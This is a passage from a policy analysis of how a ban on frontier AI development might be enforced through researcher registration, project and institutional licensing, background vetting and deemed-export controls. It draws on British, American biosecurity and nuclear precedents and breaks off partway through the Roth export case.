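Violations by people who were never covered suggest that a test is too narrow, but they are difficult to count. An authority that investigates only covered people will find violations only among them, so its list will appear to have missed no one. To check the list, it needs cases that came to light in some other way, such as tips from whistleblowers. Suppose tips lead to ten proven violations and six of the violators were never on the list. The authority should find out what those six had in common, though ten cases are too few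 to estimate precisely what share of violators the list misses. Finding no violations would be harder to interpret, since it could mean either that people are obeying the ban or that the authority is failing to detect violations.

Officials should also watch for companies that reduce the number of covered people without changing the underlying work. Companies might remove names from papers, move engineers into subsidiaries that are not on the official list, or give them new job titles. Just as many people would still know how to build the forbidden systems.

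## Registering researchers and licensing their work

Once a government has decided whom to cover, it has to decide what to require of them. The mildest option is a register, which researchers can join without needing permission to work. A license is stricter, and the authority can require one for a person, a project or an institution.

| Form | What the authority learns | What it can stop | What it is likely to miss |
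|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Names, employers and fields | Nothing directly | Anyone who stays off the register |
| License for the person | Who is qualified, and the result of any background check | One person's work, wherever it takes place | What that person is working on |
| License for the project | The plan and methods, before work begins | One line of research | Work that departs from the plan |
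| License for the institution | Who is responsible, and where the computers and records are | All restricted work at one site | People working alone |

A register would be enough for sending people the rules and telling them how to report a violation. It would help against deliberate violators only if failing to register were an offense, since the authority could then prosecute without proving what someone was researching. Licensing institutions involves far fewer applicants than licensing people, and a company that could lose its license has a reason to supervise its staff. However, institutional licensing would not cover someone working at home with a few chips.

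### Three licenses for one experiment

Britain requires all three kinds of license before anyone can experiment on live animals. The Home Office's *Animals in Science Regulation Unit* explains that a personal license lets someone carry out particular procedures on particular animals, under supervision until they have shown they are competent. A project license covers a program of work, and inspectors weigh its likely harms against its likely benefits before approving it. An establishment license covers the premises.

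Project licenses last up to five years, and the Home Office may grant them only if there is no suitable alternative to using animals, as a minister explained in Westminster Brief's *Animal Testing*. License holders report each January on the animals they used and what they did to them, according to the Royal Veterinary College's *Introduction to A(SP)A and 2025 Facts and Figures*.

The Home Office issued 472 new project licenses for animal research in 2024, about two per working day, and 2,315 were active at the end of that year, according to regulator figures cited in *Over 22,000 animals suffer in UK laboratory law breaches*, by the campaign group Cruelty Free International. Hobson's *Animal research statistics for Great Britain, 2025* (2026) reports 2,537,507 procedures in 2025, so a project license covers an average of roughly a thousand procedures a year. Inspectors can review each application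 closely because they approve programs and leave the individual experiments to the scientists. An AI authority would also need to approve programs rather than experiments, since AI researchers may change their experiments several times a week.

The regulator relies heavily on laboratories to report their own violations. It audited 68 establishments in 2024, but audits uncovered only 3% of the cases of non-compliance, while laboratories reported 69% themselves. Cruelty Free International concludes that many violations probably go unreported. Laboratories may also report themselves because the regulator controls their licenses. Self-reporting works reasonably well for accidents, but an organization hiding a banned training run would not report itself.

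### Long waits in American drug research

American researchers who want to study a controlled drug must first register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), according to the law firm King & Spalding. This registration works as a license because researchers must wait for approval. For drugs in Schedule I, the most restricted category, the DEA ordinarily refers the application to the health department, which judges both the applicant's qualifications and the merits of the study. This single decision covers what Britain's personal and project licenses cover separately, so one delay holds up both the researcher and the study.

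The typical wait is hard to establish. Representatives Blumenauer and Harris asked the DEA in a letter how long it takes on average to decide cannabis applications, according to Cannabis Business Times. The best-documented delay affected the supply of marijuana for research. The DEA invited new growers to apply near the end of the Obama administration. According to Michigan Public's *Researching Medical Marijuana May Soon Get Easier* (2019), it did not begin processing the dozens of pending applications until August 2019, after a cannabis researcher had sued it. The DEA was still nearing the end of its review when the Association of American Medical Colleges published *DEA Expands Access to Marijuana for Research*, after President Trump's first term. In MedPath's *DEA Under Fire for Seven-Year Delay in Medical Marijuana Research Application*, one would-be grower complains of a seven-year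 wait and argues that it violates a 2022 law giving the agency 60 days.

These applicants wanted to grow marijuana rather than run experiments, but a licensed researcher still cannot do a study without a legal supply. An AI authority could cause the same problem if it licensed researchers quickly but computing clusters slowly.

Legal deadlines have not reliably helped. In a letter, the Office of Representative Cohen complained that the DEA missed its deadline for issuing new research rules under a later law, the HALT Act. An AI statute could treat an application as approved if the licensing office missed its deadline. That would protect researchers from delays, but it would also let dangerous projects through whenever the office was overwhelmed. None of these accounts measures how many studies researchers abandoned.

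### Britain's checks on foreign researchers

Postgraduates and researchers from most countries need an Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) certificate before they can work on certain sensitive subjects in Britain. The government requires this to prevent them from learning skills that could help another country build advanced weapons.

The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* requires applicants to describe their planned research and give details of their past studies, jobs, publications, funding and two referees. Applications are free, take at least 30 working days to process and cannot be fast-tracked. Researchers must apply again if they change employer or job title, or if the scope of their project changes. Those who are refused can appeal, but they must wait 90 days before reapplying for the same research at the same institution.

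The scheme treats artificial intelligence as a sensitive subject for research and research degrees, but not for taught master's degrees, according to Free Movement's *Immigration Rules* (2026). An Indian student could therefore take a taught master's in AI without a certificate but would need one for a doctorate. According to the University of Oxford's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, a medical project using AI may also need clearance, because researchers must identify every subject their work touches.

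Citizens of 38 countries, including the United States, Japan and all of the European Union, are exempt, as are researchers who come to work on a Global Talent visa. The work rules apply only to employers that also hold a license to sponsor students, in practice mostly universities. They cover 21 occupations, including laboratory technicians and civil engineering technicians but not programmers. An engineer joining a private AI company would usually need no certificate. This coverage is nearly the opposite of what a development ban would need, since the scheme checks a foreign doctoral student but not the company engineer or any British citizen.

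In 2025 officials approved 28,370 applications and refused 1,343, according to the UK government's *UK strategic export controls 2025*. They refused 7.3% of researchers and 4.0% of students. The minister Seema Malhotra told the House of Commons that applications had risen from about 17,000 in 2017 to about 35,000 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Roughly 5,000 applications therefore had no decision, presumably because applicants withdrew or were still waiting. The number who withdrew because of the wait would be the best measure of lost research, but the published totals do not show it separately.

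Officials report much shorter waits than applicants do. Malhotra said that officials decide about 98% of applications within 30 working days. A written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025) counts 670 slower cases out of 33,945 between January and mid-November 2025. But in an earlier survey of 1,450 students and staff by the Russell Group, an association of research universities, student applications took 53 working days on average and just over half of students waited more than 30, according to EdCentral's summary. The scheme may have become faster since then, and people who had waited a long time had more reason to respond. Some waits are still long, and the University of York tells its departments to allow for up to five months.

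The member of Parliament Wendy Chamberlain cited actual losses in a January 2026 debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2026). The Russell Group had told her of researchers who withdrew and went to other countries, and of large businesses that left university projects because they could not wait. About a tenth of the ATAS students at the University of St Andrews had their start dates affected. Chamberlain also described a Syrian academic whose father died during the academic's routine renewal. Leaving Britain for the funeral would have meant restarting the visa and ATAS applications, so the academic missed it. Officials finished that check within the six-week standard, so the case would not appear in statistics on delay.

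### Registering research plans in advance

Scher's catalog of ways to verify a ban includes a form of project license for AI. High-risk organizations and researchers would register their plans with the authorities, who would screen them before work began. Scher gives only an outline, but combined with other mechanisms in the catalog it might run like this:

1. A team files a plan that states its question, its methods, the size of the models it will train and the chips it will use.
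2. Software compares the plan with the current rules. It clears the plan or passes it to a human reviewer, who can approve it, reject it or ask for changes.
3. The team starts work and keeps records of its meetings, code changes and use of computers, which inspectors can ask to see.
4. If the project changes direction, the team files a new plan, much as ATAS requires a new certificate.
5. If the team unexpectedly finds a much better training method, it stops and reports the discovery through a secure channel.
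6. Inspectors compare a sample of finished projects with their plans, and the authority may also review results before publication.

Scher expects approval of research plans to be most useful for preventing accidents. It would also remove an excuse for doing banned work, because either the authority had wrongly approved the team's plan or the team had committed a flagrant violation by going around the process. This holds only if plans are specific. A plan to "study how neural networks learn" could cover almost anything, so a team with approval for it could plausibly claim to have stayed within it.

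Scher acknowledges that it is inherently hard to predict what research will lead to. In 2017, for example, the transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation between English, German and French. A plan to build a faster translation system would have looked like work on a particular application, which the draft treaty leaves unrestricted. A reviewer cautious enough to reject it would also have had to reject much harmless research.

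Scher's precedents are the boards that review experiments on human subjects and the US Food and Drug Administration's review of clinical trials. Both are slow, and Scher thinks automation could make reviews of AI research much faster. But a medical board mainly judges what a study might do to its participants, and much of that is apparent from the procedure. A reviewer of AI research would have to judge what other people could later do with the results, and speeding up the review does not make those uses easier to foresee.

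Suppose that tens of thousands of researchers work in teams and file 4,000 plans a year, 1% of which would lead to banned methods. Suppose also that the software flags 90% of the dangerous plans and 5% of the harmless ones. It would catch 36 dangerous plans and miss four. It would also flag 198 harmless plans, so about 85% of its flags would be false alarms. Human reviewers could manage the 234 flagged plans, since that is half the number of new animal project licenses Britain issues in a year. The 90% detection rate is doubtful, however, because a plan that would lead to a breakthrough like the transformer may contain nothing for the software to recognize.

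### Licensing a model instead

In October 2026, the American debate about AI licensing concerned models rather than researchers. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that President Trump had signed an executive order in June creating a voluntary government review of frontier models, with no power to block a launch. A month later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, although a White House official denied that the government approves releases. The administration finalized a testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result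 a de facto licensing system and notes that the public does not know which models it covers.

A model license lets the authority test an actual system, but only after researchers have found the methods and trained it, which is what a development ban is supposed to prevent. The license also places no limits on the people involved. An engineer who leaves the company can take the methods to a new employer, even if the old one never gets permission to release its model. Licensing people or projects lets the authority act earlier, but it then has only a résumé or a plan to judge.

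### Arguments for and against licensing researchers

The US experience with regulating AI models gives some support to the argument that licensing makes rules clear. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that AI executives who had backed deregulation considered the administration's ad hoc measures worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Large companies like rules they can plan around. An individual researcher facing unwritten standards would also find it hard to plan, and would have less legal help.

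Licensing also gives the government penalties milder than prison. The Sanders and Casar bill sets a maximum sentence of 20 years, which is too harsh for someone who files a plan late. A licensing authority can send a warning, add conditions, or suspend or revoke the license. British export officials carried out 383 compliance checks on license holders in 2025, which led to 66 warning letters and two suspensions, while prosecutors approved charges in two criminal cases over export breaches. Officials found that 33% of companies were fully compliant on a first inspection, compared with 63% of those revisited after an earlier failure. The companies knew that inspectors were coming back, so the improvement may not last, but it suggests that many violators had been careless and corrected their mistakes after a warning.

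A record of approved plans would help with verification too. If a monitored cluster ran a large training job that matched no plan, inspectors would know to investigate it. Without the plans, they would have to work out from the job alone whether it was legal.

A government could use the same records, which list AI experts with their employers and specialties, to punish critics, and a foreign recruiter could use a stolen copy. Deleting the entries of people who leave the field would limit the damage, but former researchers are among the people a ban's enforcers most want to track. Licensing projects or institutions requires fewer personal details, which is a good reason to prefer it where it is sufficient.

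Licensing would also favor established organizations, because a large company can employ people to write applications and a three-person startup cannot. This advantage would matter less under a ban than it does in today's market, since nobody could lawfully build frontier systems. It would still apply to controlled research, where a newcomer might have better ideas about safety.

Critics could fairly say that some forms of licensing would require researchers to get permission to think. The animal and drug schemes apply when a scientist handles an animal or a substance, so a biologist needs no license to imagine an experiment. But AI researchers can do some of their most useful work on paper or a laptop. A government could avoid licensing thought by choosing a physical threshold, as British animal law does. The Home Office's *User guide to annual statistics of scientific procedures on living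 animals* explains that officials count procedures on zebrafish only from five days after fertilization, when the fish can feed freely. An AI law could similarly require a license only when someone trains or modifies a model above a set size. Such a law would miss advances that need almost no computation, which made up a quarter of those in Barnett's sample. That seems acceptable, because most such ideas do little harm until someone uses them in a large training run, which would need a license.

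### When licensing stops working

Backlogs are the easiest failure to measure, but an average can hide them. Even with the 98% figure for ATAS, several hundred people a year could still wait months, so an AI authority should publish its longest waits, how many applicants give up, and why.

**Blanket approval** is harder to recognize. A refusal rate below 5%, like that of ATAS, could mean that officials approve almost any application or that people likely to be refused do not apply. To find out, the authority could have a second team decide a sample of cases without seeing the first team's decisions. It could also submit invented plans that conceal banned research and count how many its reviewers approve.

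**Movement into unlicensed work** would reduce the number of licensed AI projects and increase the number in neighboring fields, such as statistics or robotics. Applicants might also switch to an exempt route, as foreign researchers in Britain can by getting a Global Talent visa. Some movement would mean the ban was working, since it is supposed to push people out of frontier research and into fields like medical imaging. To distinguish this from evasion, inspectors would have to check whether the same people were still running much the same code under a new project title.

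## Vetting researchers for reliability

An authority that licenses people will usually want to check their backgrounds first. The closest civilian model is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who in the United States may work with "select agents", dangerous pathogens and toxins such as anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and ricin. Many of the people it covers work at universities, and almost all of their research is unclassified. Controlled AI research might be similar, with scientists doing lawful work that a few people could misuse.

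### Checks on people who handle pathogens

A laboratory registers with the program and names everyone who will have access. Each person then gives the FBI fingerprints and answers questions about criminal record, drug use and mental health. The FBI searches federal databases for anything that legally disqualifies the applicant. This "security risk assessment" covers only records, so nobody interviews the applicant's friends or tries to judge character. Approval lasts three years. The FBI also gets an automatic notice if police arrest an approved person, and by 2009 it had begun checking names against a terrorism watchlist about every six months, according to *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), a report by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government.

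The disqualifying facts appear in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*:

- an indictment or conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- being a fugitive from justice
- unlawful drug use
- being in the United States illegally
- a formal ruling of mental incapacity, or commitment to a mental institution
- a dishonorable discharge from the armed forces
- citizenship of a country that the United States lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless the person is a permanent resident
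- acting for such a country, or for a terrorist organization

Someone who meets any of these conditions and knowingly possesses a select agent can go to prison for up to ten years.

The Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals in 2024, including renewals, and refused 18 people, or about 0.4% of those decisions. At the end of the year, 8,902 people had approval. Of the 18 refused, seven were in the country illegally, six had serious convictions, three used drugs unlawfully, one was under indictment and one had a disqualifying mental health ruling. None was refused for terrorism or ties to a foreign government. Four people appealed, and all lost. The program refused a similar number of people, 17, in 2023.

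NSABB interpreted a similarly low refusal rate as a sign that employers screen out unsuitable people beforehand, or that such people do not apply. The rate could also be low because dangerous people's records rarely contain any of the listed facts. The refusal rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Laboratories reported no thefts in 2024, but thefts of pathogens are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence that the checks work.

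An AI authority could copy this system fairly cheaply. If 20,000 covered researchers needed approvals as often as pathogen workers do, the FBI would process about 9,500 a year, a little more than twice its current number. The checks would find some fugitives and people with serious convictions, but nothing on the list shows whether someone would train a banned model.

### Added checks for the most dangerous agents

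In 2012 the government created a stricter category, Tier 1, for agents such as anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) requires laboratories to assess people before giving them access to Tier 1 agents and to monitor them afterward. By the end of 2024, 119 of the 230 registered institutions held Tier 1 agents.

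The laboratory, not the FBI, makes this assessment. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* suggests checking past addresses, jobs, degrees, professional licenses and references, and interviewing the applicant. Several arrests may count against an applicant even without a conviction, and openly admitting an old offense may count in their favor. For supervisors, the laboratory may also consider complaints and staff turnover. Credit checks and drug tests are optional. The guidance sets no passing score, so two laboratories could reach opposite decisions about the same person.

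The Federal Select Agent Program's guidance requires that, after approval, people have ways to report their own or their colleagues' problems that could affect safe work. Laboratories can add yearly performance reviews, health evaluations and repeat criminal record checks. Together, these measures amount to a mild personnel reliability program, which depends on colleagues reporting problems and managers acting on the reports.

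### The case of Bruce Ivins

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's main biodefense laboratory, acted alone in mailing the anthrax that killed five people and sickened 17 in 2001. Ivins had worked there since 1980. In July 2008 he died of an apparently deliberate overdose after learning that prosecutors planned to indict him, so no court tried the case.

A federal judge authorized an expert panel to review Ivins's psychiatric history, partly to determine how the country could better defend itself against such attacks (Reynolds, 2011, *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review*). The panel consisted of psychiatrists, a toxicologist and two Red Cross officials. It concluded that if screeners had known about his history of mental illness, it would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance, and so from access to anthrax.

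According to *Panel*, an Associated Press report carried by CBS News, Ivins left his psychiatric history off the laboratory's annual medical forms but gave background investigators the name of a psychiatrist who had treated him. He also signed waivers giving them access to his records, but they never requested the records or interviewed the psychiatrist. Many colleagues did not report the physical and emotional deterioration they saw in his last months at the laboratory, which included a black eye from a drunken fall. The Army had granted him a clearance in September 2004, three years after the anthrax letters, and did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009.

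There are reasons to doubt that Ivins was guilty. The FBI had traced the anthrax to a flask in his care, but the National Academies' 2011 review of the science, in a passage quoted by the blog emptywheel (2011), found that the flask was not the immediate source of the material in the letters. Someone would have had to grow more bacteria from it and purify them, and that could have been another person with access to a sample.

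The panel's psychological findings are not conclusive. ABC News (2011) reports that the panel attributed the attacks to a wish for revenge and redemption after questions about his vaccine work. A commentary in The Hospitalist objects to psychiatrists taking this kind of role in a criminal investigation because it invites bias, and warns that readers may take unpleasant traits as proof of guilt. The experts also knew whom they were studying, so they did not need to work out how many harmless employees had similar histories.

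The screening of Ivins failed whether or not he sent the letters, but better screening would have prevented the attack only if he sent them. The FBI's standard records check might not have stopped him, since seeing a psychiatrist disqualifies someone only if it leads to a formal ruling or commitment. A broader rule against mental illness would exclude many harmless people and give others a reason to hide their illness or avoid treatment.

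### Why the biosecurity board rejected a national program

In 2009, NSABB considered whether everyone with access to select agents should enter a full personnel reliability program. Such programs can include security clearances, medical examinations, psychological tests, polygraphs, drug tests and credit checks, repeated for as long as a person has access. The board decided that a national program was unnecessary at the time, mainly because it found little evidence that these checks identify dangerous insiders.

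The board had listed desirable traits, including emotional stability, sound judgment and a lack of vulnerability to coercion. Some of these were very hard to measure, and it was unclear whether they predicted insider threats. Psychological tests can often detect major mental illness, but they are much worse at detecting malicious intent. Debt, an affair or many foreign contacts might expose someone to pressure, but investigators cannot tell from these whether the person would give in. Credit checks seemed especially unhelpful for a workforce that ranges from graduate students to tenured professors.

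NSABB also worried about driving people away. Talented young scientists can choose fields with fewer rules, and research could move out of universities or the country. Isolating the remaining scientists from their peers might even increase the insider threat. The board preferred engaged leaders, close teams and reports from colleagues, but it had little evidence for these either, beyond the views of the people it consulted. The panel later described how Ivins's colleagues stayed silent, which shows how peer reporting can fail.

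M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues tested some of these fears in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (2010). They compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after Congress tightened the rules, using a less regulated bacterium, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, as a control. The numbers of papers and authors both rose. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for part of the anthrax research. Turnover among authors also increased, which did not happen with the control.

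The largest effect was on cost, with papers per research dollar falling by a factor of roughly two to five. Vetting caused only part of this. The laws also imposed new security and record-keeping rules, and federal biodefense funding had surged, which can itself lower output per dollar. Scientists stayed in the field, but the government seems to have paid heavily to keep them there. Controlled AI research might not receive a similar subsidy under a ban, since private investors would be leaving. A slower pace might be welcome for work close to what the ban prohibits, but not for safety research under the same checks.

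### What nuclear programs remove people for

The US military has long run a reliability program for people who handle nuclear weapons. The physician Herbert Abrams found that from 1975 to 1990 it removed between about 2.5% and 5% of its certified members each year, for reasons that included alcohol and drug abuse, negligence and mental health problems. This is roughly ten times the refusal rate for select agents, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the nuclear figure counts people who lost their certification after passing the initial screening.

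A high removal rate does not prove that a program removes the right people. Vetting for reliability makes more sense for nuclear weapons, where a drunk or careless guard is dangerous even if loyal. A careless AI researcher might break a rule by accident, but a large banned training run takes planning.

At the same rates, a program covering 20,000 AI researchers would remove 500 to 1,000 a year. Dismissed researchers would keep their skills and might have a grievance and no income, which would make them easier for a state outside the ban to recruit. The authority could reduce this risk by treating most problems as temporary and giving people other paid work while they recover.

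### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Any test for a rare kind of person faces a base-rate problem. Even if the test is accurate, most of the people it flags will be innocent, because there are so many more innocent people. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, considered an agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph test much better than chance.

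Suspicion thresholds matter when examiners test 10,000 employees for deception and 10 of them are spies. If the threshold is set to catch 80% of spies, 8 spies fail, but so do 1,598 innocent employees, or about 200 for each spy caught. If examiners require stronger signs of deception, only 39 innocent employees fail, but the test catches only 2 of the 10 spies.

The results for 20,000 AI researchers depend on how many would break the ban. If violators were as rare as the spies in the example, there would be 20. The earlier rough estimate, based on Scher's guess that at least 1% of frontier research effort would survive a ban, implies about 200. The table applies the Council's error rates to both numbers.

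| Violators among 20,000 | How the examiners set the test | Violators caught | Innocent people who fail | Innocent people per violator caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | To catch 80% | 16 | 3,196 | 200 |
| 20 | To spare the innocent | 4 | 78 | about 20 |
| 200 | To catch 80% | 160 | 3,167 | 20 |
| 200 | To spare the innocent | 40 | 77 | about 2 |

The test looks far more useful if violators are common. But determined violators may never register, so they may be rarer among the researchers tested than in the field.

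The error rates are probably too favorable as well. The Council judged that polygraphs are less accurate for general screening than for questions about a specific incident, and that people can learn to defeat them. Polygraphs also test whether people are concealing something about their past, so they would not identify a researcher who has done nothing wrong yet but would accept an illegal job next year.

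Scher, who cites the Council's report, notes that the CIA and the NSA require polygraphs for all their staff, and argues that even an unreliable signal could prompt further investigation. This is reasonable if the investigation can clear people quickly. In the first row of the table, 3,212 people fail. If each case took an investigator 40 hours, the authority would need about 70 full-time investigators for a year to find 16 violators. The same investigators could probably find more by following up tips from whistleblowers, because a tip concerns a particular project they can look for.

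The same arithmetic applies to psychological tests and financial checks. Screening also doesn't protect against people who change after they pass. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) notes that people accused or convicted in several major American espionage and terrorism cases had already passed screening.

### Proposals to vet AI company staff

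Recent proposals for AI companies are mainly about theft. In July 2026, shortly after a federal order had briefly cut foreign employees off from two Anthropic models, Khawam and Schnabel set out a graded system in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. It would match the depth of vetting to the harm a person could do with their access:

- For most employees, the company would check immigration status and government watchlists.
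- For people who use unreleased models or test whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, it would also review contacts with certain foreign countries, such as regular travel and business ties.
- For the few who could copy model weights or switch off safeguards, it would use a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting, and consider factors such as financial vulnerability.

Khawam and Schnabel want a person's contacts and conduct to decide most cases, rather than nationality alone. They cite an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A system that treated all foreign citizens as suspects would therefore burden much of the field and push some of its best people abroad. Even a review of foreign contacts would flag many immigrants for keeping in touch with their families.

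State law complicates these checks. If a California company hires an outside firm to investigate an employee's background, it must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the employee request a copy of the report. Security experts object that employees should not see a counterintelligence assessment of themselves. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers AI companies government help with vetting, and Khawam and Schnabel suggest that officials could keep the sensitive evidence and send the company only a recommendation. This would solve the company's legal problem, but employees could lose their jobs without learning why.

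*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat security at frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Government vetting would fit that view, and officials have access to intelligence that companies lack.

Vetting that stopped theft would help a ban by keeping dangerous models and methods away from states that have not joined it. But like any test based on access, it would miss people who work only from published research. An engineer who has no foreign ties and wants to build superintelligence at home would also pass.

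### Loyal people and forbidden research

Loyalty to a state and obedience to a ban are different qualities. A researcher with close family in China might fail a foreign-influence review despite having no interest in banned research. A former intelligence officer might pass it easily, yet believe that the country must build superintelligence before its rivals do.

How much loyalty matters depends on who is trying to break the ban. If a foreign government is recruiting experts, checking for foreign ties may identify some of the people it could approach. The check is much less useful against rogue academics, who Scher expects may have ideological motives. If the researchers' own government runs a secret project, it will want to hire loyal people. Vetting would then give it a list of trusted experts and remove many who might expose the project.

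The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then ran a large secret weapons program behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. Western governments learned a great deal about the program from Vladimir Pasechnik, a laboratory director who defected to Britain in 1989. A perfect test of loyalty to the Soviet state would have kept him out of the laboratory, and the program might have stayed secret for longer.

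American pathogen law has a related gap. Its penalties for disqualified people do not apply to "duly authorized United States governmental activity". The government needs this exemption for defensive research, but the same exemption in an AI law could make a secret state project legal for its staff. Scher suggests that world leaders publicly declare it a serious offense to take part in such a project, even on a superior's orders. The precedent is a 1973 directive in which the CIA's director told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A declaration could not stop a determined government, but it would make it harder for officials to persuade researchers that the project was legitimate.

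An authority could instead vet people on whether they have followed research rules in the past. NSABB thought past work could help somewhat in predicting future conduct, and it recommended calling former employers instead of relying on reference letters. For AI researchers, the evidence might include falsified research plans, hidden training runs or repeated attempts to avoid computing limits. This would be fairer than asking people what they think of the ban, since a critic may still follow it strictly. It would offer little protection against a government that kept the files itself and could clear its own violators.

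### Waiting times and fair appeals

A records check puts much less strain on the authorities than a full security clearance. NSABB said clearances were expensive and typically took months. If the authorities could clear 5,000 people a year, the last of 20,000 researchers would wait four years. In the meantime, the government would have to either let unvetted people continue controlled research or stop lawful work by people who might be harmless.

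Some applications to the pathogen program take years, even though the system is small. In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program considered 15 applications from new laboratories, two of which dated from 2019. It approved one of those two in 2024, and the other applicant withdrew. The applicants were institutions, so these cases do not show how long individuals wait, but a researcher cannot start work at an unregistered laboratory.

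An appeal is most useful when the person can see and answer the evidence. Most of the facts that disqualify pathogen workers are matters of record, which may be why all four appeals in 2024 failed. Someone can show that a conviction belongs to another person of the same name, but a finding of poor judgment or divided loyalty is much harder to disprove, especially if the evidence is secret.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, lost his security clearance in 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission had suspended it, citing his past Communist associations and his opposition to developing the hydrogen bomb. At the hearing, the commission's lawyer could use classified files that Oppenheimer's lawyers were not allowed to read. The FBI had also listened to his conversations with those lawyers and passed information to the commission. The hearing board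 considered him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the commissioners then voted four to one against him.

Oppenheimer was right that a loyal adviser could disagree with the government about the hydrogen bomb. He died in 1967, and in December 2022 the US Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance because the Atomic Energy Commission had violated its own rules. An AI researcher who opposed a secret state project, or argued that the ban was too strict, could also lose clearance if officials judged reliability by a person's views.

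An AI authority could avoid the worst problems with vetting by giving written reasons for its decisions, basing those reasons only on conduct, and sending appeals to people who had no part in the original decision. Secret evidence is harder to deal with. In some British national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret material and challenges it on the person's behalf. The advocate generally cannot discuss that material with the person, who may be the only one able to explain an innocent meeting or payment.

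## Controlling what researchers share with foreign colleagues

A researcher who has passed vetting can still explain a secret method to a colleague who has not. American export law already restricts some of these conversations. If the listener is a foreign citizen, the law can treat the conversation as an export to that person's country, even when both people work in the same office. Chipmakers, aircraft companies and universities have worked under this "deemed export" rule for decades. In June 2026 the government applied the rule to two AI models, and their developer shut both off for every user.

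### Which conversations count as exports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the deemed export rule. Under *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a deemed export happens when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, such as an unpublished design for an advanced chip. The rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, so a foreign engineer may be free to use a program but not to read its source code.

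A release does not require handing over a file. Boston College's *Key Definitions* gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) went further and counted the use abroad of "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States", which came close to directly controlling tacit knowledge.

Citizens and permanent residents of the United States are not foreign persons, and neither are refugees and others with protected status. A Chinese citizen with a green card can hear whatever an American colleague can, while a Chinese citizen doing the same job on a work visa may need a license. A foreign person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency determines which country counts as the destination, so someone born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. If a person's status is unclear, officials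 look at family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. Under the separate, stricter rules for military technology, every citizenship a person has ever held counts, so the same Canadian would also count as Chinese.

Whether the employer needs a license depends on how BIS classifies the technology, which country counts as the destination, who will use the technology, and for what purpose. The same chip design might need a license for a Chinese engineer but not for a Canadian one. The law firm Buchalter (2026) advises employers to settle these questions before they file a visa petition. Khawam and Schnabel write in Just Security that each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might end up elsewhere. The employer must keep that person away from the controlled work until BIS decides.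 BIS can also require a technology control plan, a written procedure for who may see what, as a condition of approval.

The largest exemption is for "fundamental research", meaning science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no commercial or security restrictions. A Chinese doctoral student can work on a new training method in an open university project without a license. The exemption does not apply if a company runs the same experiment and plans to keep the result secret. Radical Compliance's *Report Flags Higher Ed, Deemed-Export Issues* describes universities struggling to tell where the exemption ends, especially when a project has both open and restricted parts.

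BIS issues few of these licenses. In 2021, the last year covered by its *Deemed Export Licensing Archive*, it approved roughly 700, including 281 for people from China, 182 for people from Iran, 99 for people from India and 32 for people from Mexico. No other country had more than 22. By comparison, BIS processed 37,943 export license applications of all kinds in fiscal 2023, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023*. The number of licenses understates the effect of the rule, because an employer can also comply by giving a foreign engineer other work or by never hiring one.

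### A professor and two graduate students

J. Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for sharing military research with two of his foreign students. Prosecutors used the Arms Export Control Act, which covers weapons and military data, rather than the Commerce Department's rules. Under both, sharing controlled information with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, and most of Roth's sharing took place in Knoxville.

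*USA v. John Roth, et al* (Martin, 2011), an appeals court opinion, describes how the safeguards on an Air Force project failed. In 2004 the Air Force hired a small company, partly owned by Roth, to develop plasma devices for steering military drones. Roth wanted two research assistants, Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, a Chinese citizen. A colleague objected, so Bonds worked with the restricted data at the company while Dai worked without it at a university. Dai eventually gained access to the project's weekly reports anyway.

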